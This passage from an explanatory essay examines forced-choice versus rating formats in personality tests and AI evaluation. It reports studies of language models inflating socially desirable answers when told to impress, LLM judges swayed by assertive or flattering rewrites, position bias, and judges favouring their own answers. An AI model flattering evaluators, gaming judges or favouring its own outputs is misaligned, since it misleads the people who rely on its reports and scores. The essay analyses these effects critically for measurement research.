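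Measuring many traits is another way to manage without reversed pairs, because scores on correlated traits can help estimate each other. Bürkner calculated that in a widely used personality inventory, each of the five broad scores shares 23% of its variance with the other four, on average, while each of the 30 narrower scores shares 81% with the other 29. But measuring more traits requires more pairs, because if the number of pairs stays fixed, each extra trait leaves less information about the others. The method also relies on knowing how the traits correlate, and Seitz and colleagues note that faking inflates the correlations between desirable traits on rating scales. If faking does the same to forced-choice scores, using correlations from honest respondents could make applicants' scores less accurate.

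Test authors can also include a few mixed blocks and match the statements in each as closely as possible on desirability, for example by pairing a mildly flattering statement with a mildly unflattering one. Li and colleagues tested this by building four forced-choice versions of one questionnaire, each with the same 60 statements about six traits in 20 blocks of three. They measured the desirability gap in each block as the largest difference between any two of its statements on a five-point scale. At first, 2,147 people answered honestly. Three months later, 1,177 of them answered again as if applying for their dream job.

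| Version | Mixed blocks | Average desirability gap | Rise when faking (d) | Correlation with ratings, honest answers | Variance in outcomes explained, honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 12.3% |
| 3 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 12.9% |
| 4 | 12 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 16.7% |
| Ratings | – | – | 0.47 | – | 18.1% |

Version 4, with the worst matching, was easier to fake than ordinary ratings, probably because an unflattering statement makes the flattering one beside it look better. Version 1 resisted faking best but measured the traits least well. Version 2 was a good compromise. Its three additional mixed blocks brought its scores much closer to the ratings, and faking still raised them less than it raised the ratings.

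Close matching also preserved rank order better, though by a smaller margin. After correction for unreliability, honest and faked scores had a correlation of 0.81 in version 1, 0.71 in version 4 and 0.72 for ratings, with versions 2 and 3 in between. Forced-choice scores were less reliable than ratings (about 0.7 compared with 0.84), and an employer has to use the uncorrected scores, so some of the advantage would be lost in practice unless the test were longer.

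Ratings explained the most variance in outcomes, but many of the outcomes, such as job satisfaction, were also measured with ratings. People who favour high numbers on one rating scale tend to favour them on another, which makes ratings look more predictive than they are. For more factual outcomes, such as education and wages, ratings explained 8.5% of the variance and the four forced-choice versions explained 7.2% to 9.9%.

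Li and colleagues recommend mixed keying in no more than about 30% of blocks. On a five-point desirability scale, they would allow statements to differ by up to 0.5 in ordinary blocks and by between 1 and 1.5 in mixed ones. They also suggest asking people to rate the statements again after they have been grouped into blocks, since statements rated as similarly desirable on their own may not be when seen together.

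## Forced-choice questionnaires answered by language models

Language models that fill in personality questionnaires tend to describe themselves as agreeable, conscientious and calm. Developers train them to be helpful and inoffensive, which explains the flattering answers, but researchers learn as little from these answers as employers learn from a keen job applicant's self-ratings. Several teams have therefore tried forced-choice questionnaires. Here the model is the respondent, so psychometric findings, including those on the problems with equally keyed pairs, apply more directly than they do to a leaderboard.

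### Fifty personas told to impress

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.5. They created 50 personas with Big Five scores drawn at random, using the correlations between traits found in people. They turned each score into adjectives, with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to mark the level. Each model answered as each persona twice, once told to be honest and once told to make a really good impression.

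The models also answered in two formats. In one, they rated 60 statements from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw the same statements in 30 pairs and marked which statement in each pair described the persona better, and by how much, on a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the desirability of every statement 30 times on a nine-point scale. An optimization program then paired statements about different traits to make the gaps in desirability as small as possible. The largest gap was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03. The matching therefore relies on ratings from two of the nine models tested. It is probably suitable for people too, since the two models' ratings of 100 trait adjectives correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

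Okada and colleagues scored the pairs with Thurstonian IRT and the ratings with a comparable model for rating scales. For each model and trait, they calculated the shift from honest to impressive answers by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the changes across personas. All 45 shifts were significant and in the desirable direction with ratings, but only 4 were significant with matched pairs.

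Under honest instructions, the correlation between the personas' true and estimated scores was often higher for ratings than for matched pairs, though with pairs it stayed above 0.50 for most models. Okada and colleagues recommend ratings for recovering a persona under honest conditions, and matched pairs when the model may give answers that make it look good.

### A shift the pairs could hardly register

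In the ratings, models told to impress raised their scores on every desirable trait at once. Equally keyed pairs register such a shift poorly. Okada and colleagues seem to have guarded against this by requiring mixed keying in 40% to 60% of pairs, and the final test has 12 mixed pairs out of 30. But all 12 involve neuroticism, the only one of the five traits on which a low score is desirable.

| Pair | Original keying | Keying if neuroticism becomes emotional stability |
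|---|---|---|
| "Respect others" / "Remain calm under pressure" | Agreeableness +, neuroticism − | + and + |
| "Cut others to pieces" / "Dislike myself" | Agreeableness −, neuroticism + | − and − |
| "Get chores done right away" / "Make friends easily" | Conscientiousness +, extraversion + | + and + |
| "Need a push to get started" / "Find it difficult to approach others" | Conscientiousness −, extraversion − | − and − |

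Once neuroticism is renamed, all 30 pairs are equally keyed. Close matching makes this almost inevitable, because two equally attractive statements usually both describe strengths or both describe weaknesses.

The scoring model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model raises all the desirable traits by two standard deviations, and that the statements in a pair have loadings of 1.0 and 0.8. The difference between their utilities, which Okada and colleagues scale by dividing it by √2, then changes by

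(1.0 − 0.8) × 2 / √2 = 0.28

If one statement described a strength and the other a weakness, the change would be (1.0 + 0.8) × 2 / √2 = 2.55, nine times as large. The models could therefore have faked equally in both formats and still produced about 45 significant shifts in one and 4 in the other. The matched pairs do show that the models rarely favored one desirable trait at the expense of another, which is what matching is meant to achieve.

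The reported accuracy in recovering the personas is too low to be good evidence that the pairs measure levels as well as relative standing. With emotional stability in place of neuroticism, the correlations between the personas' traits average 0.31. For that average, Clemans's formula gives a correlation of about 0.74 between true scores and perfectly measured ipsative scores. A test with no information about level could therefore easily pass the 0.50 that Okada and colleagues treat as acceptable. Their scoring also assumes uncorrelated traits, so, unlike some tests for humans, it cannot use correlations between traits to infer a persona's level. Comparing each persona's true average over the five traits with its estimated average would settle whether the pairs measure levels, and the data are public.

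Okada and colleagues define recovery for both the instruction to answer honestly and the instruction to impress, but report it only for honest answers. Recovery under the instruction to impress matters because a model could respond by marking "about the same" for all 30 pairs. Every persona would then get the same scores, and the average shift could still be close to zero. When people faked their answers to graded comparisons, their rank order also changed even though average scores shifted little.

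The measure of faking can even improve when faking scrambles the personas' order. If honest and faked scores have the same spread and a correlation of r, dividing by the standard deviation of the changes gives

d / √(2(1 − r))

where d is the usual effect size. A d of 0.5 becomes 1.12 if r is 0.9, but only 0.35 if r is zero. This also makes the comparison with human faking studies, which mostly report d, a loose one.

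The formats also differ in length, with 60 ratings and 30 choices. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that this puts forced choice at a disadvantage in recovery. If all the error were random, doubling the length of a test whose scores correlate 0.60 with the truth would raise the correlation to 0.73. However, extra pairs of the same kind would not supply the missing information about level. The shorter test probably has an advantage on faking, because noisier scores lower r and so shrink the measured effect. With 50 personas and a correction for so many tests, a shift must also reach about 0.5 to be significant. Some of the 41 other shifts could therefore fall in the range that Okada and colleagues mark for caution, which starts at 0.2.

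### Temperature and differences between models

Li, Shi and colleagues (*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, 2025) asked six models, without giving them a persona, how well statements described their "nature as an AI". They grouped 120 statements into blocks of three whose desirability ratings were within two points of each other on a ten-point scale, and scored the models' rankings by points. They conclude that forced choice captures differences between models better than rating scales do and is less affected by temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

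Their experiment cannot support the claim about temperature, because they raised it from 0 to 1 in eleven steps for forced choice but kept it at 0 for ratings. The forced-choice results were also mixed. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed, while those of GLM-4-9B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o changed considerably at temperatures above 0.7.

The evidence that forced choice distinguishes between models is also weak. GPT-3.5-turbo stood out from the other models on ratings but resembled them on forced choice. Forced choice did separate the traits within each model more clearly than ratings, for example by placing conscientiousness well above agreeableness. Points scoring encourages this separation because a model has to rank the three statements even if they all fit it equally well.

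Li and colleagues also report consistency scores of 0.78 to 0.93 for forced choice and 0.33 to 0.85 for ratings, but the two scores measure different things. The forced-choice score is the share of presentation orders in which a model ranks two statements the same way, and random rankings would score about 0.66. The rating score compares answers to positively and negatively keyed statements, and a model that answered 4 to everything would score a perfect 1. GLM-4-9B had the lowest forced-choice score and the highest rating score.

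One of the rating results is an argument for forced choice. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 0.33 means that its positively keyed and reversed statements scored an average of 4.7 points apart, out of a possible 6. It must have rated opposite statements both high or both low, which a ranking question does not allow.

### Utilities for outcomes

Other researchers use forced choice to measure what a model prefers. They apply Thurstone's law in its original form, which gives scores to the options, as on a leaderboard where the model is the only voter. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. For most experiments, the team asked each question ten times and averaged over both orders of the options.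 They then fitted a mean and a variance for each outcome, without modelling correlations between outcomes.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for more capable models. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in AI. They also reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

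That exchange rate comes from fitting the utility of N lives in each country as a·ln(N) + b. If two countries have the same slope a and intercepts b₁ and b₂, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). When a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, the slope is small, and a mild preference for one country produces a very large exchange rate. With a slope of 0.2 and variances of 1, a utility gap of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one, although the model would choose the favored country 63% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal.

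A low rate of cycles shows that a model applies some stable ordering, since random answers would produce many cycles. It does not show where the ordering comes from. For example, a program that always chose the option with more cheerful words would produce no cycles.

### Indifference and the order of the options

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat the comparison of lives in 11 countries. When they offered four graded answers without a midpoint, its answers formed a hierarchy of countries. When they added a "No preference" option, the model chose it for every pair. They conclude that the question format largely created the preferences.

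Their result also fits a model that has slight preferences and has learned to call all lives equal. In Thurstone's account of ties, a high enough threshold hides every preference. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such preferences if asked directly. They also found similar utilities across languages, phrasings and option labels in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but those checks still offered only two options, so they don't show the effect of adding a neutral answer.

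A neutral option makes a large difference for other models too. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the values they favored in concrete dilemmas. When the abstract questions allowed "equal preference" or "depends", models gave those answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Discarding those answers made the two rankings agree better, raising the rank correlation for Llama-3.1-405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices remained. A researcher can therefore get a high or a low correlation from the same model by changing which answers are allowed.

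Models also favor options listed in a particular position. GPT-4o picked option A when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, regardless of which was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always choosing A as a learned way to express indifference, and they show that averaging over both orders improves the fit.

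An ordinary position bias would produce the same pattern, because a fixed push toward A decides only the close cases. Averaging over the two orders has different effects under the two explanations. Suppose a model prefers x by 1 unit of log-odds, which alone would make it choose x 73% of the time, and also has a push of 3 units toward option A. It chooses x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% when x comes second, an average of 55%. Averaging removes the advantage of position but makes a real preference look close to indifference.

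Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, analysed each order of the answer options separately. Five models judged which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity, at six levels of severity. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model. There were 60 sets of choices, one for each combination of model, severity level and option order, and the majority choices formed a consistent ranking of the principles in 36 of them. Reversing the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. This criterion is strict, because seven principles have 5,040 possible rankings and even a swap between two nearly equal principles counts as a change. But some changes were large. At one severity level, reversing the options moved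 physical harm from the worst violation to the sixth worst in Grok's ranking.

When averaged over orders and severity levels, the rankings of four of the five models were coherent and nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the separate rankings. This result is the best evidence that analysis can create coherence, but it applies only partly to *Utility Engineering*, which averaged over two orders of the same question rather than over different scenarios. All five models answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues note that models allowed to elaborate can reach different conclusions.

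### Whether the preferences affect behavior

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, replicated the fits on seven newer models. Thurstonian utilities fitted in four domains predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices. They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They asked for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told the model that if its text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each prompt had two versions, one naming an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other naming one from the bottom third.

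Judge models that did not know which outcome was at stake favored the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The same judges favored texts written after the models were simply urged to do well 77% of the time, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. Promising to fund something harmful made the texts worse.

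This is good evidence against treating the utilities as motives for effort, but effort is only one kind of behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and others in which models' preferences predicted both their refusals and their advice on donations. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models also named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions.

Researchers have also applied the method in new areas. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses it to study educational values. The paper describes the method as validated for comparisons of lives, but GPT-4o's hierarchy in those comparisons disappeared once a neutral answer was available. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compares versions of a model using 12,500 choices among 500 concepts, and gives every concept the same variance. Its margins of error do not correct for order effects.

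### What a trait score describes

A person's trait score is supposed to describe the person before and after the test, but each model in Okada's study could produce 50 different profiles on request. Each score therefore describes a model playing a particular persona under a particular instruction, so Okada and colleagues interpret the scores as response tendencies under standardized prompts and do not claim that models have human-like dispositions.

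A questionnaire is enough for some purposes, such as checking whether a tutoring chatbot has adopted the patient persona its company gave it. In such cases, it may matter little whether the questionnaire uses forced choices or ratings. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) compared a three-way choice with ratings for 50 personas played by GPT-5.4, and every significant association between traits and strategies kept the same direction across the two formats.

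A claim about a model's personality needs scores that stay much the same across reasonable prompts. Khan and colleagues had a model judge cover letters that expressed different cultural values, and found that its apparent preferences could change greatly with the prompt. Switching between comparisons and separate ratings moved the preferences by 0.03 to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1, depending on the cultural value. Asking the model to give its reasons first moved them by up to 0.77. Researchers who test only one prompt could easily mistake such an effect for a difference between models.

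Item response theory also needs a population of respondents to set the scale and estimate the loadings. Okada and colleagues treated each completed questionnaire as a separate respondent and pooled them across all nine models, 50 personas and two instructions, for up to 900 respondents per format. Zero on their scale is therefore the average of a pool in which half the answers came from models told to make a good impression. Dropping those answers, or adding a tenth model, could change every score.

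The alternatives also have problems. Distinct models are few and closely related, and repeated runs of one model vary mainly with the temperature setting. Personas provide plenty of variation, but they predetermine the result. If a description calls the persona extremely outgoing, the model will endorse all the statements about parties and conversation, and the loadings will be high. Without a persona, its answers to those statements might not correlate. Wasson and colleagues cite several studies in which models' answers did not reproduce the item groupings on which the questionnaires are based.

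Outside observers may measure a model's personality better than self-description does in either format. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) had other AI agents rate a model's personality, and these ratings agreed with human judgments more closely than the model's own questionnaire answers did. Averaging over more observers made the ratings more reliable, up to about five to seven observers.

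## Which judge biases a comparison removes and which it keeps

When a judge, human or AI, scores a chatbot's answer, a simple model of the score is

score = quality + severity + taste × feature + noise

Severity is the judge's general strictness or generosity, and it shifts all of that judge's scores equally. The feature could be length or confident wording, and taste is how much the judge likes it. If the same judge scores two answers, subtracting one score from the other gives

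difference = difference in quality + taste × difference in feature + difference in noise

A comparison cancels a judge's severity because severity shifts both scores equally. A strict judge who scores two answers 2 and 3 and a generous judge who scores them 5 and 6 both prefer the second. A judge's taste for a feature, such as length, cancels only if both answers have the same amount of it. If one answer is longer and the judge likes long answers, the longer one still has an advantage.

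Brown, Inceoglu and Lin give the same derivation for questionnaires in *Preventing Rater Biases in 360-Degree Feedback by Forcing Choice*. They add that stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change a judge's choices either, as long as it affects both items equally.

### Severity that depends on the language

Comparison mostly removes the bias that language produces. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight AI evaluators the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Four were LLM judges that rated answers from 1 to 5, and four were reward models, which developers train to score an answer's quality with a single number.

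The LLM judges' average scores for the same content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The judges tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web. But for most judges and languages, the better of two answers in the same language got the higher score in more than 90% of pairs.

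One reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly on safety questions. With a single pass mark for all languages, 23% of the English answers passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", an answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. In both languages, the model gave a higher score to an answer that challenged the premise, so both comparisons were correct. But a filter using its scores would have blocked the worse answer only in English.

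Some of the bias varies from item to item, unlike severity. When Zhou and colleagues corrected each language's scores by a constant, the gap in pass rates shrank by 61% on average. Some items still scored unusually high or low in particular languages, which accounted for 19% of the variance in the corrected scores. This item-specific bias cancels only if it affects both answers in a pair equally. The constant bias also fails to cancel if the two answers are in different languages. For example, if a user gets one answer in Hindi and one in English, the Hindi answer may start with an advantage.

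The reward models scored each answer separately, so each comparison was the difference between two existing scores. These results confirm the arithmetic but do not show that judges do better when they see two answers together.

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLM judges agree more with human preferences when they see two answers together. The researchers collected human grades for qualities such as fluency, tone and local knowledge in pairs of chatbot answers across 47 language varieties. Eight LLM judges then graded the answers from 1 to 5, either one at a time or in pairs, and the researchers inferred each judge's preference from its grades. Seeing both answers raised agreement with human preferences by 10 to 18 percentage points. GPT-4.1's agreement, for example, rose from 42% to 59%.

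This gain cannot come from removing severity, because subtracting two separate grades already does that. More likely, the second answer reduces noise by giving judges something to compare the first with. Written grading criteria, which also provide a standard, helped much more when judges saw one answer than when they saw two. The judges still graded both answers and could give ties, so the study supports side-by-side reading more than forced choice.

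### When style changes the verdict

Other experiments found that comparison made judges easier to distract. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six older chatbots, and recorded which answer a judge preferred. They had an AI model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. The rewrites reversed about 35% of side-by-side preferences, but only 9% of the preferences inferred from separate scores on a seven-point scale.

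The judges were a small and a large model from each of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Being larger did not clearly make a judge less likely to reverse its preferences. Averaged over the three styles, the large Llama model reversed 38% of its side-by-side preferences and the small one 33%.

In a second experiment, both answers followed three checkable formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, but one answer also had a distracting style. The judges had to assess only the formatting, so a tie was correct. Judges scoring the answers separately gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges comparing them side by side declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the instructions allowed ties.

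Separate scores might have tied because style did not affect them, or because the scale was too coarse to show the effect. Suppose confident wording adds 0.1 points to a judge's impression, and the judge then rounds to a whole number. The wording would change about one score in ten, so about 90% of pairs would tie. A side-by-side judge with the same preference and no noise would choose the confident answer every time. An answer that follows every rule may also have the top score already, so style cannot raise it.

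A third experiment helps distinguish these explanations. Tripathi and colleagues compared an answer that followed all three rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. Making the worse answer assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of side-by-side judgments, especially when it broke only one or two rules, but hardly changed the accuracy of separate scores. If the scoring scale were too coarse to show small differences, separate scores should have been inaccurate when the worse answer broke only one rule, so they do seem to have been more robust here.

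The evidence is weaker for open-ended questions. When the team made the answers of the lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, they rose sharply in a ranking based on side-by-side judgments. A ranking based on separate scores moved less, but that stability came with some loss of accuracy, since it had placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six, near the bottom.

The benefits in *MENLO* and the harm found by Tripathi and colleagues are compatible if seeing two answers together reduces noise but doesn't change the judge's taste. In the hypothetical example below, the worse answer sometimes gets a bonus of 0.3 points for style. The noise in the judged difference between the answers has a standard deviation of 1 when they are scored separately and 0.4 when they are judged side by side. The last two columns show how often the judge prefers the better answer.

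| Lead in quality | Style bonus for the worse answer | Separate scores | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 69% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 58% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 58% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 46% | 40% |

Pairwise comparison helps as long as the judge's preference for a style counts for less than the difference in quality between the answers. When it counts for more and favors the worse answer, reducing noise makes the judge choose that answer more consistently. This is most likely between closely matched models, such as those at the top of a leaderboard. Seeing answers together may also strengthen the style preference, because people notice finer differences in desirability when two statements appear side by side.

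Tripathi and colleagues tested four judges, all from 2024, so their figures of 35% and 9% may not apply to current judges. Scoring answers separately does not reliably prevent bias, because a scorer can learn biases from comparisons. In 2026, Arena described a reward model that scores one answer at a time but was trained on pairwise votes. It predicts human preferences 8% to 10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5. If voters like confident wording, a model that predicts their votes well has to give it higher scores.

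### Halo and the choice between statements

Halo, in which a general impression colours every specific rating, adds another term to the model:

rating on a criterion = merit on that criterion + general impression + noise

Whether the impression cancels depends on what the judge compares.

| The judge compares | What remains, apart from noise |
|---|---|
| Two statements about one answer | The difference between its merits on two criteria |
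| Two answers on one criterion | The difference in merit plus the difference in general impression |

Forced choice at work usually compares two statements about the same person. For example, a manager's colleagues decide whether "leads the team" or "draws accurate conclusions" describes the manager better, and liking the manager favours both statements. AI evaluation usually compares two answers on the same criterion. A judge who likes one answer may call it both more accurate and clearer, so asking about several criteria can measure the same liking several times.

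Bartram found better results with forced choice in 2007, but researchers at that time scored such tests by counting points, so Brown and colleagues thought the format's true benefit was still unknown. They analysed 4,675 assessments of 922 managers in 21 British organisations, completed by the managers themselves and their bosses, peers and subordinates. Each questionnaire had 160 statements about 16 competencies, arranged in blocks of four. Raters said how often each statement was true of the manager, then marked the most and least descriptive statements in the block.

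Brown and colleagues scored the ratings with and without an extra factor for whatever raised or lowered all the ratings together. They scored the choices with Thurstonian IRT.

| | Ratings | Ratings with extra factor | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between competencies | 0.51–0.65 | 0.06–0.12 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Agreement between two raters of one manager | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
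| Correlation of others' assessments with the manager's personality test | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The ranges in the first row cover the four kinds of rater, and the second row leaves out self-assessments. Forced choice distinguished between the 16 competencies, which ordinary ratings barely did, and colleagues agreed more about each manager's strengths when they used it. Adding the extra factor to the ratings worked almost as well.

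The very low correlations probably exaggerate the benefit. Some managers really are good at most parts of the job, so competencies should correlate to some extent. All the statements were positively keyed, and choices between statements keyed in the same direction give little information about a person's overall level. If everyone's scores on the 16 scales added up to the same total, the average correlation would be −0.07, not far below the 0.04 to 0.06 that Brown and colleagues found.

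The extra factor may also have reflected real merit. Two raters of the same manager agreed on it about as well (0.24) as they did on single competencies in the uncorrected ratings (0.25). Brown and colleagues suggest that raters exaggerate the virtues of the same managers, perhaps to help them or because they share an idea of what a good leader does, but those managers may also have been better. The gains in agreement are therefore stronger evidence for forced choice than the fall in correlations.

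General impressions also affected some statements more than others. Among bosses, the extra factor had a loading of 1.74 on "Is effective in leading others" but 0.36 on "Pays attention to the political process". If a block contained both statements, most of the effect of the boss's general impression would remain in the comparison. Test authors therefore need to match statements by how strongly a general impression affects them.

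### A block for judging one answer

An AI evaluator could reduce halo in the same way by using the design described earlier, in which a judge marks which statements describe a single answer best and worst. The table gives a sample block with invented figures. "Fit" is how well each statement describes the answer, and the halo loading is how much the statement gains when the judge's general impression improves by one unit.

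| Statement | Criterion | Fit | Halo loading | Appeal to a neutral judge | Appeal to a charmed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Puts the main point first" | Clarity | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| "Keeps to what the user asked" | Relevance | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| "Gives facts that a reader can check" | Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| "Mentions the main exceptions" | Completeness | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

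The charmed judge's impression is two units better than the neutral judge's. The charmed judge would rate the answer much higher on all four criteria, but both judges rank the statements in the same order. Their rankings differ if the last statement is replaced with "Is insightful", which has a fit of 0.5 and a halo loading of 1.6. The neutral judge still ranks the new statement last, but the charmed judge ranks it first, with an appeal of 3.7.

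An evaluator can estimate the loadings by having judges rate many answers on each statement separately and fitting a general factor, as Brown and colleagues did. This factor will again mix liking with real quality, but matching still works because it requires only that the statements in a block load equally on that mixture.

As with Ann and Ben, an excellent answer and a poor one can produce the same ranking, so such blocks are more useful for finding an answer's relative strengths than for choosing between two chatbots.

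### Style control

Style control is the leaderboard's substitute for desirability matching. A simple form adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that i beats k = sᵢ − sₖ + β(zᵢ − zₖ)

Here z measures a feature of each answer, such as its length, and β is the voters' average preference for it. The program estimates β together with the models' scores. The scores predict how the models would do if their answers had equal amounts of the feature.

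Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a lead of 70 Elo points, and A's answers are usually longer. If the extra length adds 0.25 to A's log-odds of winning, A's adjusted lead is 27 points, equivalent to winning 54% of votes. We can estimate the effect of length from these votes only if the difference in length varies between pairs of answers. If every answer from A were longer by the same amount, we could not tell whether A won through length or quality.

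LMArena called its 2024 controls for length and formatting a first step towards separating style from substance, but they cover only features that someone has chosen to measure. Words are easy to count, while an assertive tone, which misled the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study, needs a separate measure.

Another obstacle is that style and substance are connected. A long answer may win because it covers an exception that the short one missed, and the estimated preference for length, β, can include part of that advantage. Brown and colleagues describe a similar problem with an old correction for halo, which subtracted each manager's overall score and so also removed any real all-round competence.

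Evaluators could instead try to prevent these biases by editing the answers before judging them. Tripathi and colleagues told an AI model to make answers more distracting while keeping the facts, and an evaluator could use the same method to give both answers a similar tone and length. This would suit factual questions better than requests for a speech or a poem, where style is part of the quality. The judge would also be comparing answers slightly different from the ones users receive.

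Organisers can also measure substance separately. In July 2026, Arena introduced a leaderboard that combines human preference with the factual accuracy of answers. Combining the two can penalise confident errors that voters miss, and nobody has to identify every feature that made those errors attractive.

### Developers who select for taste

Style matters more when developers can try several versions of a model and publish the one that voters like best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) criticised Arena for allowing this. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, they recall that their own open-weight model, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in too few battles compared with proprietary models. When they asked Arena why, they learned that a few developers were privately testing multiple variants.

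Arena replied that any developer could do so under a policy it had published in March 2024. It also disputed Singh and colleagues' argument that testing many variants could add 100 points or more to a model's score, saying the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated the effect at about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes arrived.

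Arena's figure is reasonable if the variants' scores differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes from matches against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best-scoring of 50 equally good variants would then be overrated by about 14 points on average. Another 3,000 votes on the chosen variant would halve that overestimate.

Real differences between variants do not fade as votes accumulate. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten will be about 31 points above their average. For 50 variants to produce a gain of 100 points, the standard deviation would have to be about 44. The dispute over the size of the effect therefore depends mainly on how much developers' variants differ.

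Arena regards a lasting gain as an improvement in the model and says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is correct if "best" means most popular. But if the variants differ mainly in confidence or friendliness, the winner may only suit the voters' tastes better, and it will keep its lead when people with the same tastes cast new votes.

In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This would correct for choosing a variant that scored well by luck, but not for choosing one because voters liked its style.

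Singh and colleagues also reported a 112% gain from training on Arena data. Arena objected that they had measured it on Arena-Hard, which uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge. The objection is fair, since the result does not show how much human voters would have preferred the trained model. But the result does suggest that data from one leaderboard can help a developer score higher with the judge on another.

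### The order of the answers

A comparison can also add a bias that scoring a single answer avoids, because a judge who sees two answers may prefer the one in a particular position. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their experiments partly because they had a strong position bias. The researchers showed every pair to the other judges in both orders and combined the results.

Showing both orders removes the advantage of position, but how strong the preference looks depends on how the evaluator combines the answers. In the earlier example, a model preferred x by 1 unit of log-odds and favored the first option by 3 units. Averaging the percentages made the preference for x look weak. Averaging the log-odds, 4 and −2, gives 1, which corresponds to the correct figure of 73%.

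This calculation needs the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. An evaluator without them could run each pair in both orders several times and fit a position term. If the evaluator shows each pair in only one order, position bias can also contribute to cycles.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

When an LLM judge compares its own answer with another model's, it may favour the one that resembles its own writing. The two answers do not share this resemblance, so the comparison keeps the bias. Hiding the models' names does not help if the judge is responding to style.

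In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose its own answers in 68%.

The comparison with human votes matters because a good model should often prefer its own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that studies often measure self-preference by how much higher a judge scores its own answers than other models'. That gap combines bias with real differences in quality, so Chen and colleagues use separate reference judgments to estimate quality.

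Human votes provide a similar reference, but voters have their own tastes. The judge may also favour its own answer because it misunderstood the question. If a model makes a calculation mistake and then judges two answers to the same problem, it will probably prefer the answer with its own mistake. It might just as easily prefer another model's answer with the same mistake, which would be poor judgment but not self-preference. Evaluators can test for self-preference by replacing the judge's answer with an equally wrong one from another model.

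Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference in 20 models using pairs of answers of equal quality. More capable models did not reliably show less of it, so choosing the most capable judge may not solve the problem. A simpler precaution is to exclude judges from comparisons that involve their own answers or those of closely related models, and to have models from other developers judge those pairs.

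## Intransitive judgments

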